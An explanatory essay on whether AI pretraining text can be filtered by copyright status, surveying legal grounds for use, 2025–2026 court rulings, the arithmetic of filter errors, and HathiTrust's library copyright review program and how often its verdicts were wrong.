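# Can AI training text be filtered by legal status at web scale?

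## What is the legal status of a text?

A language model learns to write by repeatedly predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Developers call this text the pretraining corpus because smaller, more specialised rounds of training follow. They measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a modern corpus often has trillions of them. Most of the text comes from the public web, where programs called crawlers follow links and save each page they reach, including news stories, forum posts, manuals and recipes. Developers also add books, scientific papers and computer code.

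Most AI training text is under copyright, and most of its authors never gave permission to train on it. A text's legal status is whether someone may lawfully copy it for a given use in a given country, and on what legal basis. The nearest precedent for sorting text this way comes from libraries and archives, which digitized millions of books and papers and had to decide which ones they could open to the public. They left a long record of how they decided and where they went wrong.

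Copyright covers nearly all text on the web because it arises automatically. Under the Berne Convention, which nearly all countries have joined, an author owns the copyright in an original text from the moment of writing it, without registering it or adding a © notice. A missing notice on a web page is therefore no evidence that its text is uncopyrighted. In the US and the European Union, copyright in a new work usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. The web began only around 1990, so almost no text written for it is old enough for its copyright to have expired. Bare facts, short phrases and simple lists fall outside copyright, but the rest of a typical crawl has a copyright owner.

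### Four grounds for using a text

The simplest ground is the public domain, where no copyright protects the work. The copyright may have expired, as it has in the US for anything published before 1931. It may never have arisen, as with the opinions of American federal judges. Or the owner may have given it up. Whether copyright ever arose is harder to judge for machine-written pages. The US Copyright Office decides case by case whether a work made with AI contains enough human authorship to be protected, according to *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026), a presentation from the non-profit Creative Commons.

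An open licence is a standing permission from the owner for anyone to copy, change and share a work for any purpose. Creative Commons publishes the best-known ones, including CC BY, which requires only credit. Some of its other licences forbid commercial use or changes, so they are not open in this sense. Licensors can grant only the rights they hold, and Hollich notes that a licence applies only to their own contributions. A blogger who marks a page CC BY and quotes a whole chapter of someone else's novel on it has licensed the blog post but not the chapter. Specialists call such third-party material an insert. Reposting an entire page of someone else's work under a licence that the poster had no right to give is called licence laundering.

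Direct permission is a contract between an owner and a developer, such as a newspaper's agreement to supply its archive. It is the clearest of the four grounds, but nothing in the text shows that the contract exists. An article that one company has paid for looks the same to the crawler of a company that has not.

The large commercial corpora mostly depend on legal exceptions to copyright. In the US the exception is fair use, which judges decide case by case after the copying has happened. They weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took and the effect on the market for it. The EU instead has a specific rule in Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) explains that this article obliges member states to allow copying of "lawfully accessible works" for text and data mining, meaning the automated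 analysis of digital text to find patterns and other information. Owners can opt out by reserving their rights. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief written with Meta's financial support, places this rule between the nearly unrestricted access that some Asian countries allow and an opt-in regime, where a developer would need a licence for every item. Biga adds that the European rule works only if reservations are standardised and machine-readable, which a filter would also need.

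A copyright exception depends on who is copying and why, so it does not pass to others along with the text. According to Hollich's summary of the German case *Kneschke v. LAION*, non-profit research bodies may lawfully scrape works to build AI training datasets. A company that later downloads such a dataset still needs its own legal basis for copying it.

### One book, several answers

Suppose a New York publisher released a novel by an American author in 1952. US law at the time gave the book 28 years of copyright, which the owner could extend by filing a renewal with the Copyright Office in the last of those years. If nobody filed, the copyright expired at the end of 1980, and anyone in the US has been free to copy the novel since then. A renewal would have extended the copyright by 67 years, to the end of 2047.

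In Germany, the form does not matter. German law counts 70 years from the author's death, which protects the novel until the end of 2050. The general EU rule would end protection sooner, because a work from outside the EU is protected for no longer than it is in its home country. But member states could keep older treaty commitments, and Germany has one with the US from 1892. So the novel may be out of copyright in one EU country and protected in another.

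If the author were British and the novel had first been published in London, with the same dates and no American edition within 30 days, it would probably be under copyright in the US as well. In 1996 the US restored copyright to most foreign works that had lost it for lack of a renewal or notice, provided that their home country still protected them. The novel's US copyright would last until the end of 2047.

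Legal status also depends on the edition. A 1999 reissue of the New York novel might include a new introduction with its own copyright, so a scan of that reissue would be partly free and partly restricted. A cover photograph or a long quotation could have yet another owner. Legal status also changes over time, since the copyright on another year's works expires somewhere each 1 January.

Which of these cases applies depends on the year and place of first publication, the renewal record, the author's nationality and death date, the edition, and the country where the copying happens. Even the novel's full text is not enough to distinguish the cases, and a web page that reproduces a chapter will usually give none of these facts.

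### Where the courts stand

Judges have also made a text's legal status depend on how the developer got the copy and what the developer does with it. As of December 2026, they disagree on many points, and several leading cases are unfinished.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the maker of the Claude models. According to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on their books was fair use, but that Anthropic had violated their rights by saving more than seven million pirated books to a "central library" that it would not necessarily use for training. Another judge gave final approval to a settlement on 20 July 2026. It pays about $3,000 a book, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books used to train* (2026), and some owners who opted out are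 still suing. Because the parties settled, no appeal court ruled on Alsup's view of training, and it binds no other judge. A filter based on the ruling would have to identify where each file came from, because pirated and purchased copies of a book contain the same words.

Meta also won on training in *Kadrey v. Meta* in June 2025, on narrower reasoning. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria found Meta's use of thirteen authors' books highly transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose, and that the record held no evidence of harm to the market for them. Other authors might bring that evidence. The thirteen have asked for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can’t Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta’s Seeding Defense* describes the last live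 part of the case as a separate claim that Meta shared pirated books with other users while downloading them through BitTorrent. In October 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to name the people who decided to download the books, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). Chhabria held the training to be fair use even though Meta had taken the books from pirate libraries. If his reasoning holds, a filter would need to exclude the books whose sales a model can be shown to hurt, and it could not recognise them from their words because the evidence lies in sales figures.

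On 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the ruling against the AI developer in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Thomson Reuters runs Westlaw, a legal search service whose editors add headnotes, short summaries of points of law, to court opinions. Anyone may use the opinions freely, but not the headnotes. Ross, a start-up that wanted to compete with Westlaw, did not feed headnotes to its system directly. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) recounts that a contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, each with a legal question and several passages from opinions, and that the contractor's drafters turned thousands of headnotes into questions. The trial judge compared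 2,830 headnotes with the questions and the opinions, and found that for 2,243 of them no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

Ross's product was a search engine that returned existing passages and wrote nothing new, and the court stressed that Ross meant to replace Westlaw. It is therefore uncertain how far the ruling applies to general language models. The case does show how a filter can miss copyrighted text. A filter that admits all court opinions would also admit the headnotes printed above them, and one that checked each document's source would have passed the memos, which were new documents containing someone else's sentences.

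European courts have disagreed on whether a trained model is itself a copy of the works it was trained on. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy, because it does not store the works, according to Hollich's summary. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty has since taken the case to the Court of Appeal. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, brought by the German society that collects songwriters' royalties, a Munich court held that ChatGPT infringed copyright both by storing song lyrics in the model and by reproducing them in its answers.

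The Munich court went further this year against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), published by a journalists' union with an interest in the matter, reports that the judges likened the model to an MP3 file, which also stores a song imperfectly but can still reproduce it. They held Suno liable even for training in the US. If this view spreads, filtering would mainly need to prevent memorization, a model's ability to reproduce training text word for word or nearly so. Lyrics are a hard case because they are short and the same song appears on many sites, so catching most copies may not be enough.

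The EU's highest court has not yet ruled in *Like Company v. Google*. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered an opinion on 3 November 2026, but it does not bind the judges. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press notice, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained on the Hungarian publisher's articles. Szpunar nevertheless answers that the text and data mining exception generally permits training, but calls some of these views provisional. Infringement is more likely, on this reading, when a chatbot fetches a news article live and repeats its wording so fully that the user doesn't need the original, which no filter on the pretraining corpus can prevent. If the judges agree, a filter for training in the EU would look for opt-outs and for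 pages that the developer had no lawful access to, and could keep the remaining copyrighted text.

India has only an interim answer. In July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to stop OpenAI from using the published reports of the news agency ANI. Kishor (2026), in *OpenAI can use copyrighted content to train ChatGPT*, reports that the judge treated training as "fair dealing", India's copyright exception. Verma, in *Has "private use" become an AI safe harbour?*, says this provisionally stretches a clause on private use to cover commercial training. ANI has appealed, arguing that the statute lists specific exceptions and that none allows commercial use on such a scale. The appeal bench set the next hearing for 5 December 2026, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). A filter would have no reason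 to remove published news on Bansal's view, but if ANI wins, it would have to remove nearly all of it, except where a publisher had agreed.

### Two errors and two kinds of filter

A filter makes a false accept when it lets in a text whose status should have kept it out, and a false reject when it keeps out a text the builder could have used. Which texts count as errors depends on the ground the builder relies on. If a news article is free to read and its publisher has not opted out, a company training in the EU under Article 4 is probably correct to let it in. The same article would be a false accept for a company that has promised to use only public domain and openly licensed text.

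The two errors do not weigh equally when free text is rare, as the following invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that 5 percent of a million web pages are free to use. A filter lets in 90 percent of the free pages and wrongly lets in 5 percent of the restricted ones, which sounds respectable. It accepts 45,000 free pages and 47,500 restricted ones, so more than half of the resulting corpus should not be there. In general, if *p* is the share of free pages, *b* the chance that the filter accepts a free page and *a* the chance that it accepts a restricted one, the restricted share of what comes through is

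(1 − *p*)*a* / ((1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*).

To reduce the restricted share of the corpus to 1 percent in the example, the filter could accept only about one restricted page in 2,000. Anyone who reports a filter's accuracy has to say whether they mean the share of restricted pages the filter accepted or the share of the corpus that is restricted.

Builders can choose between two basic designs. One admits only what someone has shown to be free, often using an allowlist of approved sources or works. The other admits everything except what someone knows to be restricted, using an exclusion list of works, websites or owners. Both can admit a page with a clear CC BY notice and reject a bestseller on a publisher's list. They differ on undetermined texts, whose status the evidence does not settle and which are very common on the web. Many of these are probably orphan works, which are still in copyright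 but whose owners nobody can identify or find. The first design excludes undetermined texts, so its typical mistake is the false reject, while the second admits them and accumulates false accepts. In the invented example, an exclusion list that named 100,000 of the restricted pages would still admit 850,000 others.

The choice between an inclusion list and an exclusion list tends to follow the legal basis for copying. An exclusion list suits an exception with an opt-out, because copying is allowed unless the owner objects. A corpus built on licences needs an inclusion list, which leaves out orphan works indefinitely because no owner can be found to license them.

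## How did libraries determine the status of millions of books?

American university libraries have faced this sorting problem since 2008, when a group of them founded the HathiTrust Digital Library to preserve and share scans of their books, many of them made by Google. By January 2025 it held more than 18 million items, according to HathiTrust's *Public Domain Champions* (2025). Anyone can search the words in them, but most readers can see the pages only if HathiTrust treats the book as out of copyright or the copyright owner has agreed to open it. In April 2010 the University of California had 1.1 million books in HathiTrust, but the public could read only about 122,000, according to California Digital Library's *HathiTrust Rights Status Assignment Process Updates and Recommendations* (2010).

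HathiTrust's software assigns each book a status from its library catalogue record as soon as the scan arrives. Trained library staff then review some of the books that the software has closed.

### Rules that run on the catalogue record

The software needs three facts: the year of publication, the country, and whether the US federal government published the work. California Digital Library's *HathiTrust Rights and Copyright Issues* gives the cutoff years that apply in 2026:

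- Books published in the US before 1931 are open to everyone, as are most federal documents of any date.
- Books published elsewhere before 1901 are open to everyone.
- Books published elsewhere from 1901 to 1930 are open only to readers in the US.
- Everything else stays closed.

The cutoffs move forward every January, because the software counts back 95 years for American books and 125 for foreign ones. The 95 years come from US law, while the 125 are an estimate of how long a foreign copyright might last, since in most countries the term depends on when the author died and catalogue records seldom give that date. HathiTrust used a more cautious estimate in 2010, when the cutoff for foreign books was 1869.

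Library catalogues contain many uncertain dates, and the software resolves most of them by assuming a late one. If a cataloguer knew only that a book came out in the 1900s and entered "19uu", the software replaces each "u" with a 9 and treats the date as 1999, according to HathiTrust's description of the algorithm. If the record gives a range of years, the software generally uses the later year. The rules are therefore much more likely to close a public-domain book by mistake than to open a copyrighted one. In one case, a stray bracket in the date "1912]" kept a public-domain book closed. According to the University of California, tens of thousands of federal documents may be closed because their records lack the right marker.

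HathiTrust's *Rights Database* records each verdict as a pair of codes. One code, the attribute, gives the status:

| Attribute | Status | Who can read the pages online |
|---|---|---|
| pd | public domain | everyone |
| pdus | public domain in the US | readers in the US |
| icus | in copyright in the US | readers outside the US |
| ic | in copyright | nobody, with a few exceptions |
| und | undetermined | nobody, with a few exceptions |

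The other code gives the reason. "Bib" means software derived the status from the catalogue, "ren" means someone researched the renewal, "ncn" means the book has no copyright notice, and "add" means someone looked up the author's death date.

Gore Vidal's novel *The Judgment of Paris* was published in New York in 1952. Its catalogue record shows that it was published in the United States after the cutoff and not by a government, so the rules assign it the code ic/bib and close access to it. They would do the same for any other American novel from that year, whether or not it was still under copyright.

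### Choosing the books to review

Most owners of American copyrights from before 1964 let them lapse after the first 28 years. A New York Public Library project estimated that 25 percent of the 642,000 works registered between 1923 and 1963 were renewed (University of California, 2022). Catalogue records don't show whether a copyright was renewed, so someone has to search the renewal records for each book. In April 2010, HathiTrust held at least 700,000 books from those years.

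Staff at the University of Michigan Library began the search by hand, using spreadsheets to check more than 55,000 volumes. A grant from the Institute of Museum and Library Services, a federal agency, then paid for a web application called the Copyright Review Management System, which went live in July 2009. *Finding the Public Domain* (Adler, Bonfiglio and colleagues, 2016), a manual for other libraries, describes how the system worked.

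Every night a script picked candidates from the volumes that HathiTrust had added or changed in the past day. A volume qualified if it was an English-language book published in the US from 1923 to 1963 that the automatic rules had marked ic/bib, unless it was a federal document, translation or dissertation. These limits matched the research tools. Stanford University had put the renewal records for books into a searchable database, but periodicals, photographs and maps would have required slow searches through the Copyright Office's old printed catalogues. Books from 1964 or later never needed renewing, so a missing renewal was not evidence that their copyright had lapsed.

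The pool of candidates grew to more than 300,000 volumes. Each night the script filled a smaller queue from this pool, with more books than the reviewers could finish in a day. The newest additions generally came first because someone was more likely to want them, and administrators could move up a book that a reader had requested. The system locked a book while someone was working on it. It put books that already had one review ahead of unreviewed ones and never gave anyone the same book twice.

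### What a reviewer checked

The reviewers were library employees, most with no legal training. By 2016 there were over 60 of them at 19 institutions. They signed a statement before they could see copyrighted scans, and practised on books whose copyright status was already known. *Finding the Public Domain* (Levine, 2016), a short account with the same title as the manual, reports that people who doubled their hours did not double their output. Levine, who led the project at Michigan, came to think that six to ten hours a week was ideal.

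The system showed each scan next to its catalogue data and linked to the research tools, and a flowchart set the order of the questions. Reviewers first checked that the scan was complete and matched its record. If it did not, they reported the fault and the book left the queue. The pages from the title page to the table of contents usually contained most of the information they needed: the date, the publisher, the edition, and any sign that other people had written or illustrated parts of the book.

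Reviewers next checked for a copyright notice. A book published in the US before 1978 without one almost always lost its copyright at once, so they marked books with no notice pd/ncn. The planners chose not to build the review around this test because a scan might be missing the page with the notice.

For a book with a notice, the reviewer searched Stanford's database for a renewal. A copyright from 1952 had to be renewed during 1980 or on the last day of 1979. For books from before 1950, the owner had to renew in the year leading up to the 28th anniversary of publication. If the reviewer found a renewal record, they marked the book ic/ren and stopped searching. If not, they marked it pd/ren. Because pd/ren depended on finding no record, Adler and colleagues told reviewers not to trust a single empty search, but to try the author's full name, the surname alone, the whole title and single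 words from it.

For *The Judgment of Paris*, a reviewer would search for "Gore Vidal", "Vidal", the title and perhaps "Paris". The surname alone might bring up renewals for Vidal's other books, and the reviewer would have to check that this one was not among them. Rapp reports in *HathiTrust's Copyright Detectives* that the project found the novel to be in the public domain, which surprised its staff because owners appeared to renew literature more often than most other books.

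This case was easy because Vidal was American and the novel first appeared in New York. If the author was foreign, or if the book might have appeared abroad first, a missing renewal did not show that the book was in the public domain, because the 1996 restoration might have revived its copyright. Reviewers looked up the author's nationality in the Virtual International Authority File, which combines libraries' records about authors, and the book's publishing history in WorldCat, a shared library catalogue. The team found no practical way to check large numbers of books for a prompt American edition, which would have ruled out restoration. A reviewer who could not settle a case, or who found photographs with other owners, could mark the book und/nfi, for "needs further investigation".

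### Two reviews and an expert

Two reviewers judged each book independently, and the system compared their answers overnight. If both chose the same status and reason, their judgment stood. An expert checked a new reviewer's work even when the other reviewer agreed.

Disagreements went to an expert only if the outcome could change what the public saw. If one reviewer called a book in copyright and the other could not determine its status, the book would stay closed either way, so the system recorded it as undetermined without further review. If one chose pd/ren (public domain) and the other ic/ren (in copyright), an expert looked at the scan and both sets of notes and decided. A book could open only if two people agreed that it was in the public domain or an expert had confirmed it. An expert could also record a neutral mark, which the staff called the Swiss option, when a reviewer had made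 a defensible judgment that did not prevail.

The second review slowed the work. Michigan's staff had made about 3,700 determinations a month under the old method, but only about 1,500 during the first months of the new system. At first the project manager was the only expert who could settle conflicts, so the reviewers had to slow down to the manager's pace. The project later trained several experts.

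In the simplest case, two reviewers search for a copyright renewal for Vidal's novel, find none and enter pd/ren. The novel's entry changes from ic/bib to pd/ren that night.

That determination covers only American law. In Germany, the novel may be under copyright until the end of 2082, because Vidal died in 2012. HathiTrust can code an unrenewed book pdus/ren, which opens it only in the US. But its example of such a book, *Cheese Production in Nebraska* from 1938, was coded pd, which opens a book to readers everywhere.

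### Passing the verdict on

Many libraries own the same books, and HathiTrust stores every scanned copy as a separate volume. In 2010 a reader could open Michigan's copy of a 1960 biography of the writer Hamlin Garland but not the University of California's identical copies, because only Michigan's had been reviewed. The developers later made the system apply each verdict to other volumes with the same catalogue number. After reviewers judged one scan of Sabine Baring-Gould's *A Book of Ghosts* (1904) in October 2012, two more copies automatically received the same verdict. A third belonged to a different edition and needed its own review. If another library adds a copy of a reviewed edition years later, the system applies the earlier verdict.

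The system does not copy verdicts between volumes of the same work, because the volumes may have been published in different years. It also does not copy a pd/ncn verdict. The scan that reviewers saw may have lacked a notice only because a page was missing, and copying the verdict would spread that error to every other copy.

Each night the system sent its new verdicts to HathiTrust's rights database in a plain text file listing each volume, its status and the reason. Renewal numbers, death dates and reviewers' notes stayed in the review system, so the rights database shows that a book is pd/ren but not who searched for what.

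When information conflicts, the rights database follows a fixed ranking. Catalogue rules have the lowest authority. Google's judgment that a book is viewable in the US can open a book that the catalogue rules had closed, and human research overrides both. An agreement with the owner, or a restriction to protect someone's privacy, overrides the research. An administrator's manual setting overrides everything else. New information replaces old only if it ranks at least as high, so a corrected catalogue record cannot undo a reviewer's work.

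### When the author's death decides

Copyright in Britain, Canada and Australia usually depends on when the author died, so renewal records don't help determine a book's status. With a second grant, from 2011 to 2014, the team extended the review to about 170,000 English-language volumes from those countries, published between 1872 and 1944. The team chose these volumes because reviewers could read English and the three legal systems were similar.

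The limits on publication year came from human lifespans. Someone who published a book in Britain in 1875 at the age of 20 would have had to live past 90 for it to be in copyright in 2016. Adler and colleagues therefore treated anything more than 140 years old as out of copyright without review. British copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, and few authors die in the year a book comes out, so reviewing books less than 70 years old would have wasted time.

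The reviewer identified the author from the title page and looked for a death date in the Virtual International Authority File, the Library of Congress's author records or Wikipedia. The software then calculated when the copyright expired, because people easily get this wrong by a year. For example, if a British author died in 1944, the book entered the public domain on 1 January 2015. The program suggested a verdict, which the reviewer could accept or change. Reviewers most often changed it because the book contained someone else's material. For Canada the program used a term of 50 years after death, which was the law at the time. Canada has since moved to 70 years for authors who died in 1972 or later, so the same calculation would now open some books too early.

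Books by several authors were harder to assess, because the copyright term usually runs from the death of the last surviving author. The interface had only one field for a death date, so reviewers typed the others into their notes. Government publications from these countries were generally out of copyright 50 years after publication, and reviewers recognised them by a line such as "Crown Copyright Reserved" or by the royal coat of arms.

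The same book could then have a different status under American law. Suppose a British author published a novel in London in 1935, with no American edition, and died in 1950. British copyright ended in 2020. But the book was still protected in Britain in 1996, so the US restored its copyright there, which runs until the end of 2030. Its code is icus/gatt, after the trade agreement that led to the restoration. Readers in Britain can open it on HathiTrust, but readers in the US cannot.

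A small pilot with Spanish books suggested that reviewing books by author could be faster. The Universidad Complutense de Madrid supplied a list of authors and their death dates, and the team considered only authors who had died long enough ago for Spain's term of 80 years after death to have expired. Three reviewers went through 730 volumes in 56 hours and found 467 in the public domain. Grouping the books by author saved work because reviewers could use one death date for all of an author's books. Adler and colleagues thought that organising a whole project this way could save much more, but the main reviews never did so.

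### A shortcut for state documents

Federal documents are free of copyright by law, but state documents are not. Hall (2020), in *HathiTrust Copyright Review of State Government Documents*, describes a review of state publications from 1923 to 1977 in which reviewers checked only for a copyright notice. Most state agencies had never printed one, so reviewers could usually determine a volume's status from the scan alone. Of 119,918 volumes, 101,613 were in the public domain.

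Only 3,258 volumes had a notice. Of these, 1,537 were from 1964 or later and were in copyright. The other 1,700 or so could have been in the public domain if nobody had renewed their copyrights, but the team chose not to search the renewal records and left those volumes closed. The review took 35 people 8,125 hours, or about four minutes a volume, including both reviews and any expert decision but not training or management.

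### The scale of the work

The table gives the main counts. A volume is one scanned copy, so the number of distinct titles is smaller.

| Review | Volumes reviewed | Found in the public domain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US books, 2008–11 | over 170,000 | nearly 87,000 | Adler and colleagues |
| US books, total by February 2016 | 330,369 | 177,150 | Levine |
| British, Canadian and Australian books, by February 2016 | 180,988 | 143,570 | Levine |
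| US state documents, 2014–19 | 119,918 | 101,613 | Hall |

The HathiTrust Copyright Review Program reviewed its one-millionth item on 2 June 2022. By then the collection had 570,594 determinations that a work was in the public domain in the US, according to Knowledgespeak's *HathiTrust Copyright Review Program passes 1 million milestone*. Member libraries had contributed more than 80,000 hours of staff time, or just under five minutes an item. Price (2022) reports in *HathiTrust Copyright Review Passes 1 Million Milestone* that more than 200 people had taken part over fourteen years.

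The budget for the first three years was $578,955 from the grant and $655,898 in matching funds. That is about $7 for each of the 170,000 volumes, including the cost of building the system.

The work continues at a slower pace. In 2024 reviewers opened 27,000 items and found 5,700 still in copyright. They also recorded when those copyrights will expire, so HathiTrust can open the books without reviewing them again. Every 1 January it checks its stored records of authors' death dates, and in 2025 it opened another 4,000 items this way.

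The automatic cutoff also advances on 1 January. On that day in 2026, HathiTrust opened more than 78,000 volumes published in 1930, according to the University of California. That figure probably includes some that were already open. Two weeks earlier, Everybody's Libraries had reported that more than 20,000 items from 1930 were open, many through copyright review, and predicted that over 50,000 more would open on New Year's Day.

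## How often were the libraries wrong?

A reviewer's verdict on a book can differ from another reviewer's, from an expert's, or from one the project has already accepted. These disagreements don't show whether the accepted verdict was true. To find that out, someone has to look for any renewal record or foreign edition that the reviewers missed. HathiTrust's review system stored every judgment, so its managers could easily count how often people agreed, but they had much less evidence of how often the agreed verdicts were right.

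### How often people agreed

Adler and colleagues report that roughly 30 percent of reviews went to an expert. In the review of British, Canadian and Australian books, this meant about 130 new conflicts a day. One expert could look at about 200 a day, but the team advised having four to spread the work and cover for staff changes.

Before trainees worked on live books, they had to complete at least 100 practice reviews with an accuracy of more than 92 percent. Accuracy meant giving the same answer as an earlier review that the project had already accepted, so a trainee who repeated an old mistake was marked correct. Adler and colleagues reasonably describe the threshold as confirming that a trainee could follow the process.

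The practice books were probably also easier than the live ones. The program that picked them skipped any book on which an expert had used the neutral Swiss option. It also skipped books that the system had recorded as undetermined because one reviewer said "in copyright" and the other could not tell.

### What double review can miss

A disagreement rate gives a rough idea of the error rate, but only under strong assumptions. Suppose that reviewers choose only between "open" and "closed", that each is wrong with probability *p*, and that one reviewer's mistake does not make the other's more likely. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in a share of cases equal to

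2*p*(1 − *p*).

If two reviewers each err independently on a share *p* of books, they make the same mistake on a share *p*². If they disagree on 30 percent of books, *p* is about 18 percent. Out of 100,000 books, 30,000 would go to an expert, and the reviewers would agree correctly on about 66,600 and wrongly on about 3,400. Nobody would look at those 3,400 again, because agreement ended the review. Nearly 5 percent of the unanimous verdicts would be wrong, even if the experts never made a mistake.

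The way the project counted conflicts makes this estimate unreliable. Two reviewers had to agree on the reason as well as the status, at least for books they wanted to open. If one saw that a book had no copyright notice and the other found no renewal, both correctly called it public domain, but the system recorded a conflict. Reviewers could also answer "undetermined", so a cautious reviewer and a bolder one could differ without either being wrong. Some of the 30 percent may be books on which two new reviewers agreed, since an expert checked those too. All of this makes *p* look higher than it is. But the system did not send a book to an expert if one reviewer called it in copyright and the other undetermined, so reviewers disagreed more often than the 30 percent suggests.

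The training threshold gives a lower estimate. Two reviewers who are each wrong 8 percent of the time would disagree on about 15 percent of books and make the same mistake on 0.6 percent. The project sent books to experts at twice that disagreement rate. The easier practice books and the finer codes may each explain part of the gap.

The assumption that mistakes are independent is harder to fix, because a difficult book is difficult for both reviewers. If two reviewers know the right answer for 40 percent of the books and toss a coin for the rest, they also disagree on 30 percent of all books, but they are both wrong on 15 percent, more than four times as many as in the first calculation. The disagreement rate is the same in both cases, so nobody could use it alone to tell them apart.

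Reviewers also make the same mistake when they rely on the same tool. *Steering an Elephant*, an October 2012 Library Journal column by a member of the project's advisory board, gives an example. The first reviewers of Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* found no renewal and concluded that it was in the public domain. But the novella had first appeared in a periodical, and its renewal was in a different category of the Copyright Office's records, where someone at the second level of review found it. The column says the reviewers' process was not flawed. But a third or fourth person doing the same search would have reached the same wrong answer. Hemingway's fame may have helped, since a missing renewal for one of his best-known books looks suspicious. An obscure story with the same history would have looked like thousands of others whose copyright had lapsed.

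Adler and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, writing that double review "does not protect against any underlying flaws in our methods". It does stop one person's mistake from spreading, and they kept it even though a single review would have roughly doubled their output.

Some of the gain in reliability came from deciding fewer books. California Digital Library reported in April 2010 that the share of undetermined verdicts had risen from 8 to 17 percent since Michigan introduced the new system. John Wilkin, who conceived the system and was HathiTrust's first executive director, said in an interview that year that part of the rise came from experienced reviewers getting stuck on complicated books, which the project manager encouraged them to mark undetermined. A lawyer for the Authors Guild later filed the interview in court with the *Declaration of Jeremy S. Goldman*. By February 2016,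 reviewers had left almost 30 percent of the American books undetermined, according to Levine. Their accuracy on the remaining books is little evidence of how they would have done on the hard ones.

### Checks from outside

The Copyright Office holds the original renewal records, so the project paid it to recheck samples of the American verdicts. Adler and colleagues mention a small sample from an early stage and a second check with the Durationator, a tool for assessing whether a work is in the public domain, but say only that both were consistent with their own findings. Wilkin's *How Large Is the "Public Domain"?* (2017) reports that the Copyright Office reviewed three samples and that accuracy eventually exceeded 99 percent.

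The 99 percent figure is the closest thing to a real error rate, but there is reason for caution because Wilkin led the first grant and the audit results are unpublished. The project's final report, which Wilkin cites in a note, mentions two audits and "marked improvements" in accuracy, which suggests that the earlier samples did worse. Without the sample sizes, nobody can tell how reliable the figure is.

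The direction of the mistakes also matters. If 1 percent of the 330,369 American verdicts were wrong and every mistake opened a copyrighted book, about 3,300 of the 177,150 open volumes, or just under 2 percent, should have been closed. If most of the mistakes closed books that were free of copyright, that share would be much smaller.

Adler and colleagues warn that an audit of this kind is also only as reliable as the information reviewers supply with each book. If a reviewer had not noticed that a book was published in London first, a search of American renewal records would probably have confirmed the wrong verdict.

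Complaints from owners are another possible sign of error. HathiTrust advertises a takedown policy, and Wilkin said in the 2010 interview that nobody had ever contacted it about an insert. Reviewers looked for inserts mainly in a book's acknowledgements and did not read every page. HathiTrust's rights database sometimes rejected the reviewers' verdict, usually because HathiTrust had information they lacked, but Adler and colleagues call this "exceptionally rare".

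I would not infer much from owners' silence, since a photographer's grandchildren are unlikely to know that a picture in a 1950s textbook is online.

Complaints from copyright owners would reveal only the books that HathiTrust wrongly opened, because owners don't object when it wrongly keeps a public-domain book closed. But readers sometimes do. Wilkin said that hardly a day passed without someone suggesting that a closed book was in the public domain, and staff used these messages as a starting point for research.

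The review process was also stricter about opening books than closing them, since experts settled only the conflicts that could open a book. If two experienced reviewers wrongly agreed that a book was in copyright, it stayed closed and nobody checked their decision.

For future projects, Adler and colleagues recommend a more thorough check. Before work starts, a legal expert should examine the assumptions about copyright terms and inserts, and ideally a second programmer should confirm that the software applies them correctly. Early in the project, an outside party should recheck a random sample of verdicts. If reviewers have misidentified an author, they should redo all of that author's books. If the sample reveals a wider pattern of errors, they should redo part of the whole pool and draw a new sample. A random sample includes books on which the reviewers agreed, so it can expose shared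 mistakes that double review misses.

### A renewal rate that was too low

Mistakes about a whole class of books can do more damage than mistakes about single titles. For decades, many people believed that 93 percent of American books from 1923 to 1963 were in the public domain. The figure comes from a 1961 study of copyright renewal by Barbara Ringer of the Copyright Office. Ringer looked at works registered in fiscal year 1932 (July 1931 to June 1932) and counted how many copyrights their owners renewed 28 years later. Class A, the Copyright Office's category for books, had 57,065 registrations and 3,942 renewals, a rate of 7 percent. Ringer wrote that "only 7%" of books were being renewed, and later writers assumed the other 93 percent were in the public domain.

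But most Class A registrations were not for books. Wilkin found in the Copyright Office's annual report for 1932 that only 13,460 were for what the office called "books proper", while 26,995 were for pamphlets and leaflets, 10,489 for contributions to newspapers and periodicals, and about 6,100 for foreign works. Owners had little reason to renew a leaflet. If all 3,942 renewals had been for books proper, their renewal rate would have been 29 percent.

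Wilkin points out two more mistakes in how people used the figure. They assumed that every unrenewed work was in the public domain, although the 1996 restoration had revived the copyright in most of the foreign ones. They also applied a rate from one year to four decades. Ringer had shown that renewals were becoming more common, and HathiTrust's reviewers found the same trend for most of the period. They found renewals for 9 percent of the volumes from 1923, 13 percent from 1932 and 21 percent from 1952, before the rate fell to 12 percent for 1963. Overall, they found that only about half of the books were in the public domain.

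Carlstone, Stein, Wilkin and colleagues (2018) counted the renewals again in *Copyright Renewal of U.S. Books Published in 1932*. They had a contractor transcribe the Copyright Office's printed list of "important books" for 1932, removed duplicates, and matched the registration numbers against Stanford's renewal database. Of 8,967 registrations, 2,489 (28 percent) had been renewed.

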